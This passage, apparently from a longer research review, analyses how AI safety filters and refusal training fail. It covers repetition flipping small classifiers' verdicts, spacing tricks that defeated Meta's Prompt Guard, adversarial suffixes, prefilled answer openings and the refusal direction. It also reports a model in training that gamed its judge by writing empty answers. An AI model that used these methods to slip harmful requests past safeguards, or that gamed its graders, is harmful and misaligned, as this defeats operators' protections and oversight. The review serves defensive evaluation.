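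Input length is a competing explanation. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) shows that the first-token sink can fade without repetition when an input is longer than those used in training. This happens because the usual method of encoding position rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Queries and keys normally form two well-separated groups, which keeps most scores low and the sink's score highest. At unfamiliar distances, the rotation makes the groups overlap, and irrelevant tokens get high scores. A long run of one word could therefore confuse a model through repetition, length, or both.

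Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, avoided this problem by using short runs. Wang gave 13 open models a repeated word followed by the beginning of a new sentence, and measured how likely each model was to supply the repeated word there. The first few copies made the word more likely, but further copies made it less likely in every model, with average drops of 14% to 73% from the peak. The same pattern appeared in Spanish, Chinese, German and French. But immediately after the run, the three models Wang checked became more likely to repeat the word as copies were added, until the probability levelled off.

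Wang also measured attention in a few of the models. As the run grew, each copy received less attention, but in the models that generate text, the run as a whole received more. The equal-score example shows the same pattern: the weight on each copy falls from 10% to 0.2% as the total rises from 50% to 99%. Wang does not claim that false sinks cause the effect, and dilution alone might produce these attention figures. Repetition could change these models' predictions without making them diverge, so a model can pass a test for divergence and still handle repeated text badly.

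## When repetition changes a safety filter's verdict

A text classifier produces only a label or a score, so it cannot diverge as a chatbot does, but repetition can still change the label. In *Overflip* (September 2026), He, Lin and colleagues tested nine small safety filters on 100 short malicious prompts. When they repeated a prompt, five filters changed at least one verdict from malicious to harmless, at rates from 8% to 92%. This is much better evidence that repetition can defeat a filter for harmful requests than the ChatGPT cases, which involved harmless words and a narrow check for repetition.

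### What the rates measure

The nine filters have between 22 million and 596 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot. Developers usually make such a filter by training a general language model further on labelled examples. Five of the filters are based on DeBERTa, a family of compact models built to analyse text rather than write it. One is based on DistilBERT and one on ModernBERT, which are similar families, and two are based on Qwen, a family of models that generate text. Some of the filters are designed to detect jailbreaks, some to detect prompt injection (text that tries to override a developer's instructions, often from inside a document or webpage), and some to detect both.

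He and colleagues took prompts from two public collections and kept only short English ones that one of the nine filters labelled malicious. Most were requests for harmful help or attempts to override instructions. Each filter estimates the probability that a text is malicious and labels it malicious if that probability is above 50%. The researchers repeated each prompt verbatim and counted a change if the filter called any of the longer versions harmless. This is like keeping the best of many attempts, so a test at one fixed length would usually give a lower rate.

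The paper does not report how many of the 100 prompts each of the other filters flagged before any repetition. A filter that initially missed a prompt could not change its verdict from malicious to harmless, so a low rate of changed verdicts may partly reflect poor detection. With only 100 prompts, a measured rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

Some of the figures also conflict. He and colleagues report that the filter they used to select the prompts flagged all 100, but that it flagged 92 in a later experiment. They give its rate of changed verdicts as 92%, but in the later experiment 71 of the 92 flagged prompts, or 77%, got past it. Either rate would be a serious failure, but the exact figure is uncertain.

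A prompt's original length did not predict how many filters it would get past (the correlation was -0.08). But all the prompts were short, so the test could hardly have found a relationship.

### Why repeating everything should change nothing

He and colleagues note that developers often train small filters on short texts, while a deployed service may give them long conversations and documents. They argue that on a long repeated prompt, the filter's attention concentrates on a few structural tokens and the filter becomes less sensitive to the words that make the prompt malicious.

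The dilution described in the previous section does not explain this by itself, because the malicious words repeat along with everything else and so keep their share. Take the three tokens with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again. If attention scores depended only on the words, two copies of the text would have weights of 0.335, 0.12 and 0.045 each, and the totals for each word would be the same as before. For $k$ copies of a text with weights $w_j$ and values $v_j$, the attention output is

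$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_j \frac{w_j}{k}\,v_j = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

In DeBERTa every token can attend to every other token, so the same argument applies at every layer. Without position information, such a filter would give a repeated prompt the same verdict as the original, unless the special tokens marking the start and end of the text changed the result. The filter adds these markers only once, so they could carry less weight as the text grows. A changed verdict must therefore come from the way the filter handles position, from those markers, or from both.

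### Concentrated attention

To see what changed, the researchers looked at the marker at the start of the text. In classifiers like DeBERTa, this marker gathers information from the whole text, and the filter computes its verdict from the marker's final vector. They measured how widely the marker spread its attention in the last layer, using normalised entropy. If $a_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and the text has $n$ tokens, the entropy for one attention head is

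$$\hat{H} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \log a_i}{\log n}$$

A value of 1 means that every token gets the same weight, and a value near 0 means that one token gets almost all the weight. Four tokens with 25% each give a value of 1. If one token has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the value is 0.12.

He and colleagues say that repetition leaves attention "homogenized", which sounds like an even spread. Their figures show the opposite, since the entropy fell from about 0.95 to as low as 0.3. Suppose a prompt of $m$ tokens has an unnormalised entropy of $H$, and repetition merely divides the same attention evenly among $k$ copies. The normalised entropy would then be

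$$\hat{H} = \frac{H+\log k}{\log m+\log k}$$

This value rises towards 1 as more copies are added. A fall to 0.3 means that attention moved onto fewer tokens. Elsewhere, the researchers write that structural tokens monopolise the attention. The pattern resembles an attention sink, but they did not test whether it was one.

Showing that this concentration causes the changed verdicts is harder. The entropy dropped almost as soon as repetition began, but most verdicts changed only after much more repetition. Concentration may make a filter easier to mislead, but something else must also change as the text grows. When the researchers shuffled the words of the prompts instead, the entropy stayed high and few verdicts changed, which fits their account. But the entropy comparison covers only ten prompts on one filter, and it shows only a correlation. Yona and colleagues, by contrast, switched off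 particular neurons in chat models and observed the result. No one has run a comparable experiment on a filter by forcing its attention to stay spread out and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

The measurement also does not apply directly to the Qwen-based filters. In a model that generates text, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so a marker at the start could not summarise what follows. These filters must base their verdicts on some other token, and the paper gives no attention figures for that token.

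### The encoding of position

He and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a coarse way of encoding position. Some models sort the distances between tokens into buckets. A model might have separate values for distances of one, two and three tokens but a single value for all distances between 200 and 250. This lets a filter process texts longer than its training examples, but the encoding doesn't distinguish between distances in the same bucket. Later versions of DeBERTa work this way.

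The researchers say that three of the five affected filters use buckets and that these are the most susceptible. One of the three is based on ModernBERT. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred the encodings from the filters' behaviour and did not confirm them from documentation. Their argument is partly circular, because they use the same behaviour to identify the encoding and to show its effect.

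The ModernBERT documentation contradicts them. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), the model's developers, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, write that they chose rotary encoding, the usual rotation-based method. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists rotary encoding for the Qwen3 models too, and a Qwen3-based filter also changed verdicts, so the failure does not require buckets.

Buckets don't seem to be sufficient either. Two of the five DeBERTa filters never changed a verdict. He and colleagues write that the three jailbreak detectors whose verdicts never changed do not use buckets, but according to their own list of models, one of the three is based on DeBERTa. The group they call most susceptible includes the filter with the lowest rate of the five, 8%. The filter with the highest rate is also based on DeBERTa, so a filter's training probably matters at least as much as its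 model family.

Training on short texts has a similar problem as an explanation. Warner and colleagues trained ModernBERT on short sequences first, then on 300 billion tokens in sequences eight times as long. The Qwen3 developers also finished their models' general training with hundreds of billions of tokens from long texts. The Qwen3-based filter's verdicts, at least, typically changed at lengths well within those its base model had seen.

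A narrower version of the idea is still plausible. A base model may process long texts well, but the filter's maker may then train it to recognise malicious prompts using only short examples. The resulting filter could handle long texts but would have had no training in classifying them. The maker could test this by training two copies of the same filter, one on short examples and one on a mixture of lengths, and comparing how often repetition changes their verdicts.

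ModernBERT's attention pattern also complicates any single explanation. A token attends to the entire text only in every third layer, and to a small window of neighbours in the rest. Inside a long run of copies, most of these windows look much the same however long the run is, so any effect of total length would have to arise mainly in the layers where tokens attend to the entire text.

### Answers from the downstream model

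He and colleagues sent the 71 repeated prompts that had passed one DeBERTa-based filter to two downstream models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also sent the same prompts without repetition and sorted the responses into acceptance, refusal and misunderstanding.

| Outcome for the 71 prompts | GPT-4.1 Mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without repetition | 46 | 23 |
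| Accepted with repetition | 44 | 18 |
| Accepted both times | 41 | 13 |
| Accepted only with repetition | 3 | 5 |
| Refused both times | 19 | 33 |

Both models accepted slightly fewer prompts with repetition than without it. The few that they newly accepted may be due to chance, since GPT-4.1 Mini can respond differently to the same request on different occasions. Repetition made the attack more effective by getting prompts past the filter. Without repetition, the filter flagged 92 prompts and would have blocked them all. With repetition, 44 of the 92 (48%) passed the filter and were accepted by GPT-4.1 Mini, and 18 (20%) passed the filter and were accepted by Llama 3.1 8B.

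The paper's main results table lists different numbers as attack success rates, 41 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 33 for Llama 3.1 8B. The 41 matches the figure for prompts that GPT-4.1 Mini accepted both times. According to the breakdown in the appendix, the equivalent figure for Llama should be 13. The 33 matches the figure for prompts that Llama refused both times, so it is probably a copying error. He and colleagues repeat the 33 in their discussion and conclusion as evidence of the danger, so readers who rely on those sections will overestimate the danger.

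The corrected figures still measure how often the model accepted a prompt, not how often it gave a harmful answer. The researchers counted a response as acceptance if the model went along with part of the prompt, and they note that it may not have carried out the instructions. Many of the prompts tried to override instructions, and a model can go along with such a prompt without producing anything dangerous. The experiment also had no output filter, so it does not show how often a service with several layers of protection would fail.

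### Repetition or length

Repetition also makes a prompt longer, and length alone might change a filter's verdict. He et al. compared repetition with adding neutral sentences, which changed even more verdicts, so repetition is only one way to defeat this filter by lengthening a text. However, the added sentences made the downstream models misunderstand the prompts more often, while repeated prompts remained easy to understand.

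*LongGuard* (2026) separates the possible causes more cleanly. Its main test adds neutral material around a short labelled text, which dilutes the text by shrinking its share of the total length. A control test fills the whole length with copies of an unsafe text. The unsafe share stays at 100%, so any change in the verdict must come from something other than dilution. By this logic, the repetition experiment of He and colleagues found a failure without dilution, and the neutral sentences then added dilution.

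*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examined larger filters in services that look up documents and attach them to a user's request. It tested five filters, built on language models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, using 6,795 harmful requests and harmless passages from Wikipedia. Attaching five passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, averaged over the five filters. On average, 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the filters judged answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

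In that study, a single passage caused most of the changes in verdict and further passages added few, so the researchers conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. In two filters, though, a growing share of the changes went from right to wrong as the researchers attached more passages. Most of the filters changed slightly fewer verdicts on answers when the passages were unrelated to the request, perhaps because related material is more distracting.

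These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues. A large filter may handle long text but fail to identify which part it is supposed to judge, while a small one may fail on long text even when every part has the same meaning. The two sets of rates are not comparable, because She and colleagues applied one fixed change and counted reversals in both directions, whereas the repetition study counted only changes from malicious to harmless and had many chances to find one.

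### Tests for stable verdicts

He and colleagues recommend that developers test whether a filter's verdicts stay the same as inputs get longer. Alongside accuracy, developers would report how often verdicts change, the length at which they first change, and how the filter's attention shifts. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem entirely; one affected filter reportedly stops more than 85% of older kinds of jailbreak.

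The principle is older than today's chatbots. *MTTM* (2023) describes a test for moderation software based on the rule that a change which preserves the meaning of a toxic message should not alter its label. Such a test is cheap, because nobody has to label the changed text again. The tester only has to compare two verdicts. For a set of texts, the measure that She and colleagues call the flip rate is

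$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{texts whose verdict changes}}{\text{all texts tested}}$$

The flip rate is useful only together with the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a filter that labelled every text harmless, or blocked every text, would have a perfect flip rate of zero. He and colleagues mention that repetition sometimes turned harmless verdicts into malicious ones, but they don't report how often. Without that figure, a developer can't tell whether the filters became more lenient on long texts or just erratic. The two problems would need different remedies, since a developer could partly correct a steady drift towards leniency by lowering the probability needed to block a text.

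A developer can also train a filter to give consistent verdicts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that filters trained this way on paraphrases changed their labels less often and became slightly more accurate on average. Similar training might help with repeated prompts, since repetition also preserves meaning, but paraphrases do not prepare a filter for prompts of unusual length. Yining She and colleagues tried simpler measures, and found that letting a filter reason for longer, or instructing it to take account of the attached passages, brought only marginal improvements.

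A stability test should also match the way a service runs its filter. He and colleagues gave each filter the whole repeated text at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for two small DeBERTa-based filters, advises developers to split long prompts and scan the pieces separately. The rates therefore apply to services that do not split long prompts, and the study did not measure how many services that is.

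The researchers say they informed the makers of the affected filters and plan to release their code once their institution finishes an intellectual-property review. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the results, and no maker appears to have replied publicly. A replication could quickly settle the conflicting figures, because the filters are free to download and the original experiments ran on a laptop.

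## Small changes in spelling, spacing or wording that mislead a filter

Like repeating a prompt, making small changes to its text can cause a filter to fail. The change may be a misspelling, an odd space or a few extra words that a reader would hardly notice. Spammers used such changes long before chatbots existed, and the reason they work is still easiest to see in early spam filters.

### Meaning, characters and tokens

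A filter receives a text only as a sequence of tokens, not as a string of characters, and has to infer from those tokens the meaning that a person would judge.

A text's characters, tokens and meaning can change separately. A misspelling changes the characters and usually the tokens, but the meaning stays the same as long as the reader can make out the word. The tokens can also change while the characters stay the same, as in the earlier example of the different ways to split "cat".

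*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in models that act as judges, explains that adding characters to a word makes the tokenizer split it into smaller pieces. The vectors of those pieces give a distorted version of the word, which makes the judge worse at recognising harmful content. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, reported in 2025 that slightly altered words could get harmful text past some classifiers. Another of its reports that year described added tokens that could change a filter's verdict.

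When a filter misses an altered request, harm follows only if the downstream model can still interpret it. This is a realistic worry because filters are often much smaller than the models behind them and may misinterpret text that the larger model handles correctly.

### Word scores in spam filters

The earliest filters blocked messages that contained listed words. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports a talk in which John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, pointed out that people easily recognise disguised words that simple blocking software misses.

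Statistical filters replaced the lists with scores. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied two common types. The simpler one, called naive Bayes, gives each word $x_i$ a score based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and adds the scores up:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

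The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores above zero, and a spam message scores +2.0. The word "meeting" occurs in 3% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, so its score is log(0.03/0.10), or about -1.2. If the sender adds "meeting" and another word with the same score, the total falls to 2.0 - 2.4 = -0.4 and the message gets through. The filter's estimate of the probability that the message is spam has dropped from 88% to 40%, although the message still advertises the same thing.

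The method is "naive" because it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. It cannot represent the possibility that a sender added both words on purpose.

The scores come entirely from the training data, so a word that happens to appear more often in one kind of mail can get a strong score even if it has nothing to do with spam. Lowd and Meek's filter effectively added 0.1 to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If the training set contained equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, a rare word that occurred by chance in three legitimate messages and no spam would score log(0.1/3.1), or about -3.4, which is enough to outweigh the +2.0.

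Lowd and Meek trained two types of spam filter on messages labelled by Hotmail users, and found that adding words typical of legitimate mail could get half of the blocked spam past either one. Adding random dictionary words made evasion harder, because so much spam already contained them. One filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the other at the same false-alarm rate, but it had the same weakness. Both filters were easier to evade in a brief test at a lower false-alarm rate. Anthropic's "safety margin" uses this tradeoff in reverse, accepting more false alarms to make evasion harder. In Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests, frequent retraining helped, especially when recent messages counted for more.

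Modern filters use attention, which lets the effect of one token depend on all the others, instead of adding up fixed word scores. They can in principle learn that the word "meeting" doesn't make the rest of a message harmless. But they also learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up the same accidental associations between harmless-looking text and a harmless label.

### Prompt Guard and its successor

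The clearest modern case involves Prompt Guard, a small filter that Meta released in July 2024 to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta made it by further training an 86-million-parameter multilingual version of DeBERTa. Meta tested it on five sets of prompts, including prompts in other languages and an English set unlike the training data, and concluded that it "generalizes well to new distributions". None of the five sets specifically tested altered spelling or spacing.

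By the end of that month Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence, had found that a simple change to spacing and punctuation hid almost any attack from the filter. SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* reports that Prompt Guard flagged all 450 malicious test prompts in their normal form but only one of them, or 0.2%, after the change.

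To find the cause, the researchers compared Prompt Guard with the general model that Meta had started from. The values for certain whole words had changed a lot, including a word from the well-known ChatGPT repetition requests, which Meta had trained the filter to detect. The values for single letters had hardly changed. Training adjusts the values in a token's vector mainly when that token appears in the examples, so it makes sense that tokens that rarely appeared there changed little. The comparison doesn't prove that the nearly unchanged letter values caused the failure, since training also changes how the later layers combine letters into words.

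Prompt Guard's starting score of 100% is somewhat suspicious because few filters catch everything. The test prompts may have closely resembled its training data. All 450 prompts were malicious, so the test could not measure how often Prompt Guard flags harmless ones. Even so, the fall to 0.2% is so large that it would remain a serious problem after any plausible adjustment.

Some coverage described the result as a 99.8% success rate for the exploit, which is a miss rate in the terms used here. SC Media reports that ChatGPT and Claude both understood a prompt with altered spacing, as an attacker would want, but their refusal training still worked and both refused it. A weaker model that depended on Prompt Guard might have complied. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) classifies the weakness as a hazard and records no actual harm.

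Meta acknowledged the problem and released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) present it in *LlamaFirewall* as one of a set of safeguards that Meta uses in its own products. Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, lists a modified tokenizer intended to resist inserted spaces and broken-up tokens, but does not explain the modification or report a separate test of it.

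The documentation reports a large general improvement. Meta set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then measured how many jailbreaks it caught. The old filter caught 21.2% and the new one 97.5%. Meta attributes this to a change in the training objective, which now penalises the filter for excessive confidence on harmless examples, rather than to the tokenizer. In a separate test with AI agents, where the threshold allowed a 3% loss of usefulness, the improvement was smaller, from 67.6% to 81.2%.

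A filter can have a high AUC and still catch few jailbreaks when few false alarms are allowed. The old filter's 21.2% came with an AUC of 0.987 on the same test, which means that a randomly chosen jailbreak scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 98.7% of the time. A filter that ranked 1.3% of harmless prompts above every jailbreak and the rest below every jailbreak would have the same AUC. But a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms would sit above all the jailbreaks, so that filter would catch none.

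Unlike its predecessor, Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect only explicit attempts to override instructions, whether or not the request is harmful, so it isn't meant to flag a plainly worded dangerous question. A service that replaced the earlier version with Prompt Guard 2 without adding a content filter could lose some protection.

*Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) found that tokenization could still mislead Prompt Guard 2 about some malicious prompts, even after the tokenizer change. Meta warns that attackers may develop methods specifically to get past the filter. The change probably stopped the published trick, which anyone could have copied, but left some openings for people willing to study the new tokenizer. OpenAI's first block on repeated words had a similar result.

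### How well language models read broken-up text

ChatGPT and Claude coped with altered spacing, but a few prompts to two chatbots are weak evidence. A cleaner test keeps every character of a text the same and changes only how it is split into tokens, so any change in the output must come from the split. Jain, Day and Can (2026) did this with several open models in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*.

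In one experiment they measured how well OLMo-2-7B, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, could predict a passage from Wikipedia. The measure is the average surprise per token:

$$h = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(e_t \mid e_{<t}, W)$$

Here $e_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the passage in tokens, and $W$ is any text before the passage. With no text before it, the average surprise was about 2.5, or a typical probability of 8% for the correct next token. The researchers then put an unusually split copy of the passage before it and told the model that the two texts were identical. The average surprise fell to about 0.06, or a typical probability of 94%, so the model had clearly matched the copy to the normally split passage.

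Although nobody had trained OLMo for this, Jain and colleagues found that the benefit from the oddly split copy was larger in versions of the model saved later in training. The vectors for different splits of the same prompt also moved closer together in most layers, but further apart in the last one.

Recognising a text is easier than answering questions about it. Zheng and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo-2-7B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Its score fell from 59.5% to 43.2% with random splits and to 30.4% when every letter was a separate token. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had lost most of its advantage over guessing. A Qwen model of the same size fell only from 71.7% to 64.4% when every letter was a separate token. Models therefore differ widely in how well they can read badly broken-up text.

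More capable models also seem to handle unusual tokens better. On a set of programming problems, Jain and colleagues found that models which did well with normal tokens usually did well with unusual ones too, although the drop in performance varied between model families. If this holds for larger models, this kind of miss will become more dangerous as chatbots improve, because they will understand more of the distorted requests that a small, unchanged filter lets through.

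Unlike in these experiments, someone typing into a chatbot can change the tokens only by changing the text, because the service's own tokenizers split it. Jain and colleagues also compared re-split tokens with random typing errors, and OLMo solved more of the programming problems with the typing errors. But the errors affected only the description of each task, so the two tests may have disrupted different amounts of the prompt.

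### Judges that accept empty answers

Large models read distorted text better than small ones, so using a large model as the filter should help with changes to spelling and spacing. Large models used as judges can still be misled by other surface features of a text, as a group of researchers discovered when a training run went wrong.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training a model to solve problems, with a language model as the judge of its answers. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and wrote only very short opening phrases, which the judge kept marking correct. The researchers then tested ten existing judges on five sets of problems. They gave each judge a question, the reference answer and a response with no solution in it, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. The average share of these responses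 that a judge accepted ranged from about 1% to 81%.

These judges check whether an answer is correct, and none of the tests involved safety. But the result shows that a capable model can respond to how a text looks even when given the right answer. This could also affect safety research directly, because a judge that accepts an empty promise of help as actual help would exaggerate an attack's success rate.

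Asking the judge to reason first and then taking a majority vote did not reliably help. It lowered one large judge's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised a smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question worked much better on mathematics, reducing the large judge's rate from 87.6% to zero on one set of school problems. Perhaps a judge that has only the response and the reference answer has to compare them. Many other tasks can't be judged without the question, so this is not a general remedy.

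Zhao and colleagues also retrained the judges on 160,000 existing examples of judged answers and 20,000 new ones, each containing only the first sentence of an answer and labelled wrong. None of these sentences was among the empty responses used in the test. The retrained judge with 7 billion parameters accepted empty responses 0.1% of the time, and the one with 32 billion accepted them 0.8% of the time.

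Ordinary training as a judge produced most of the average improvement, so the added examples contributed less than they appear to from the headline figures. One of the ten existing judges started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned from the original 160,000 examples alone. It accepted only 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The added examples made more difference in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

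A judge could also get a low rate by rejecting nearly everything. The smallest model in one comparison accepted few empty responses but agreed with human graders barely more than chance. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge still agreed closely with people. Its agreement on 500 answers was 0.90, where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.91 for the judge without the extra examples.

### Benchmark scores and unfamiliar prompts

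Prompt Guard did well in Meta's tests and then failed on a change those tests had not covered. To find out whether this is a general problem, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten freely available filters built on language models, using about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts put a harmful aim into ordinary professional language, such as a business or research request, and none used odd spelling.

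The filter with the best overall score classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the filters' training data, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it.

However, the two sets have different proportions of harmful prompts. The public set contained roughly 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new one contained 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A filter that passed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. A fair comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Young's figures allow a rough calculation, partly because the listed sources add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total. The best filter caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public set and between 29% and 36% in the new one, so it did perform worse on the new set. Another filter's accuracy fell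 from 51.1% to 24.8%, almost entirely because the mix of prompts changed. It caught about 22% of harmful prompts in the public set and between 19% and 27% in the new one.

Young scores nine of the filters on both public prompts and new ones. The two rankings are almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.10), so in this test a good result on public prompts did not predict a good result on new ones. With only nine filters and 145 prompts, the true relationship could be considerably stronger or weaker.

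Young recommends choosing filters by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. This is risky because a filter that decided by coin toss would show no drop at all. The two filters with the smallest drops wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, while none of the others wrongly flagged more than 12%. Part of the two filters' apparent strength on new prompts may come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

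The labels are also debatable. One published example of a new prompt asks what protects against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Many people would want a chatbot to answer that, so letting it through was arguably correct. Young also wrote the new prompts with the filters' likely weaknesses in mind, so the results probably overstate how often ordinary unfamiliar requests would get past the filters.

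Rewording a filter's instructions can change its accuracy even when the user's text stays the same. Young tested five filters with seven versions of their instructions. Accuracy varied by about one percentage point for two of the filters, but ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% for another. That range is larger than many of the gaps developers cite when they compare filters.

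## Meaningless added text and the suppression of refusals

A harmful request that gets past a safety filter still has to get past the downstream model's refusal training. In 2023 researchers showed that a short piece of text added after a request, which they called an adversarial suffix, could make chat models answer requests they normally refused. The suffix is usually meaningless to a person. Later experiments on small open models traced much of the effect to a few tokens just before the answer, where the suffix reduces the request's influence.

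### Suffixes that worked on many models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a program that automatically produced suffixes for getting around refusals. Until then, people had mostly written elaborate scenarios by hand, and attempts to automate the work had had little success. One suffix often worked on many different requests. It could also work on models other than those used to make it, including commercial chatbots whose internal workings the researchers could not see. The highest success rates on commercial models ranged from about 2% to 84%, depending on the model. The researchers suggested that the suffixes might have carried over well to OpenAI's models because one of the open models used to make them had learned from ChatGPT's output.

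The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They also pointed to a discouraging precedent in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. After about a decade of research, developers almost never used the best defences, which were slow, reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures and stopped only narrowly defined attacks.

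Newer models have replaced all the commercial ones in that study, so its success rates are out of date. Researchers still only partly understand why adding gibberish after a request can stop a model from refusing it. The effect is odd because the request is still there in full, and the model must understand it well enough to answer it.

### The first words of an answer

Zou and colleagues designed their suffixes to make a model begin its answer by agreeing to help. A model that began this way usually went on to produce the harmful content. A model's earlier words affect what it writes next, and in ordinary writing, people rarely agree to explain something and then refuse in the next sentence.

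Qi and colleagues later found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, according to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025). Suppose a model's chance of starting with agreement when it gets a harmful request falls from 90% to 1% after training, but training doesn't change how it continues once it has agreed. The model will look safe in ordinary tests because it almost never agrees, but anything that gets it to start with agreement will expose the behavior that training left unchanged.

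Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models by adding readable text that encouraged the model to comply. They put the text either at the end of the user's request or at the start of the model's answer, which some services let developers supply. The text raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points at the end of the request and by 34.6 to 41.4 points at the start of the answer, where the smaller rise was in models that reasoned before answering.

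The two versions contained the same words and differed only in whether those words came before or after the markers that end the user's turn and begin the model's. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the examples used in safety training, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests from users but seldom show it an answer that has already started badly. The model therefore treats the supplied opening as its own words. It learned to continue text from much broader training and can do so from almost any opening, including in situations where it never learned to refuse. This was still a practical problem in November 2026, when *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), found that one open model's refusals depended heavily on how its answer began.

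A supplied opening might disable something specific to safety, or it might just exploit a model's ordinary tendency to continue text consistently. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this by preventing the early part of an answer from attending to the supplied opening. In a model with no safety training, this reduced the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening therefore strongly influences the continuation even when there are no refusals to defeat. In a chat model, which has also learned to refuse harmful requests, a supplied opening makes the two tendencies conflict.

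Kwon also tried to restore refusals in a small Qwen model by adding an internal signal of harm while the model answered 100 harmful requests. The test covered the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal to the first half of this text restored refusals in 42% of cases, about as many as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it to the second half restored them in only 6%, even at double strength, apparently because the choice to answer was already fixed by then.

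However, some of the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied made the model offer to help and then refuse in the next sentence, so an agreeable opening does not guarantee a harmful answer. To explain why other suffixes succeed, researchers had to look at what happens inside the model before it writes anything.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in models' token vectors that went with refusing. They averaged the vectors from a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference:

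$$r = \text{average}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{average}_{\text{harmless}}$$

If vectors had only two entries, the averages might be (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction involves only the first entry. In a real model, the direction usually combines many entries.

A difference between averages could be a by-product of refusing, so the researchers tested whether changing it affected the model's behavior. When they erased the direction from a model's vectors, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both changes had these effects in all 13 open chat models they tried, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They call it the refusal direction because of its effect,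 but note that it may represent something closer to "harm" or "danger".

They then used the refusal direction to study an adversarial suffix. They gave the smallest model, from the Qwen family, 128 harmful requests in three versions: plain, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. They compared the vector of the last token before the answer with the refusal direction. The match was strong for the plain requests but much weaker with the suffix, where the vectors looked like those of harmless requests. The match was also strong with random text, so the length of the added text did not cause the difference.

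Arditi and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended mostly to it and contributed much less to the refusal direction. Softmax can shift attention away from the request even if the request's own scores stay the same. Suppose the request is the three tokens from the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the suffix is one token with a score of 4. The suffix then gets 83% of the weight and the request gets 17%.

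The experiment tested one suffix on one small model, and the researchers describe it as preliminary. It showed that the shift in attention and the loss of the refusal signal occurred together, but it did not test whether undoing the shift would restore refusals.

### Blocking the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the missing test, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and repeated key parts on a small Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma, they combined 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful purpose. The researchers counted grades of 0.65 or more as successes, 0.35 or less as failures, and the rest as borderline.

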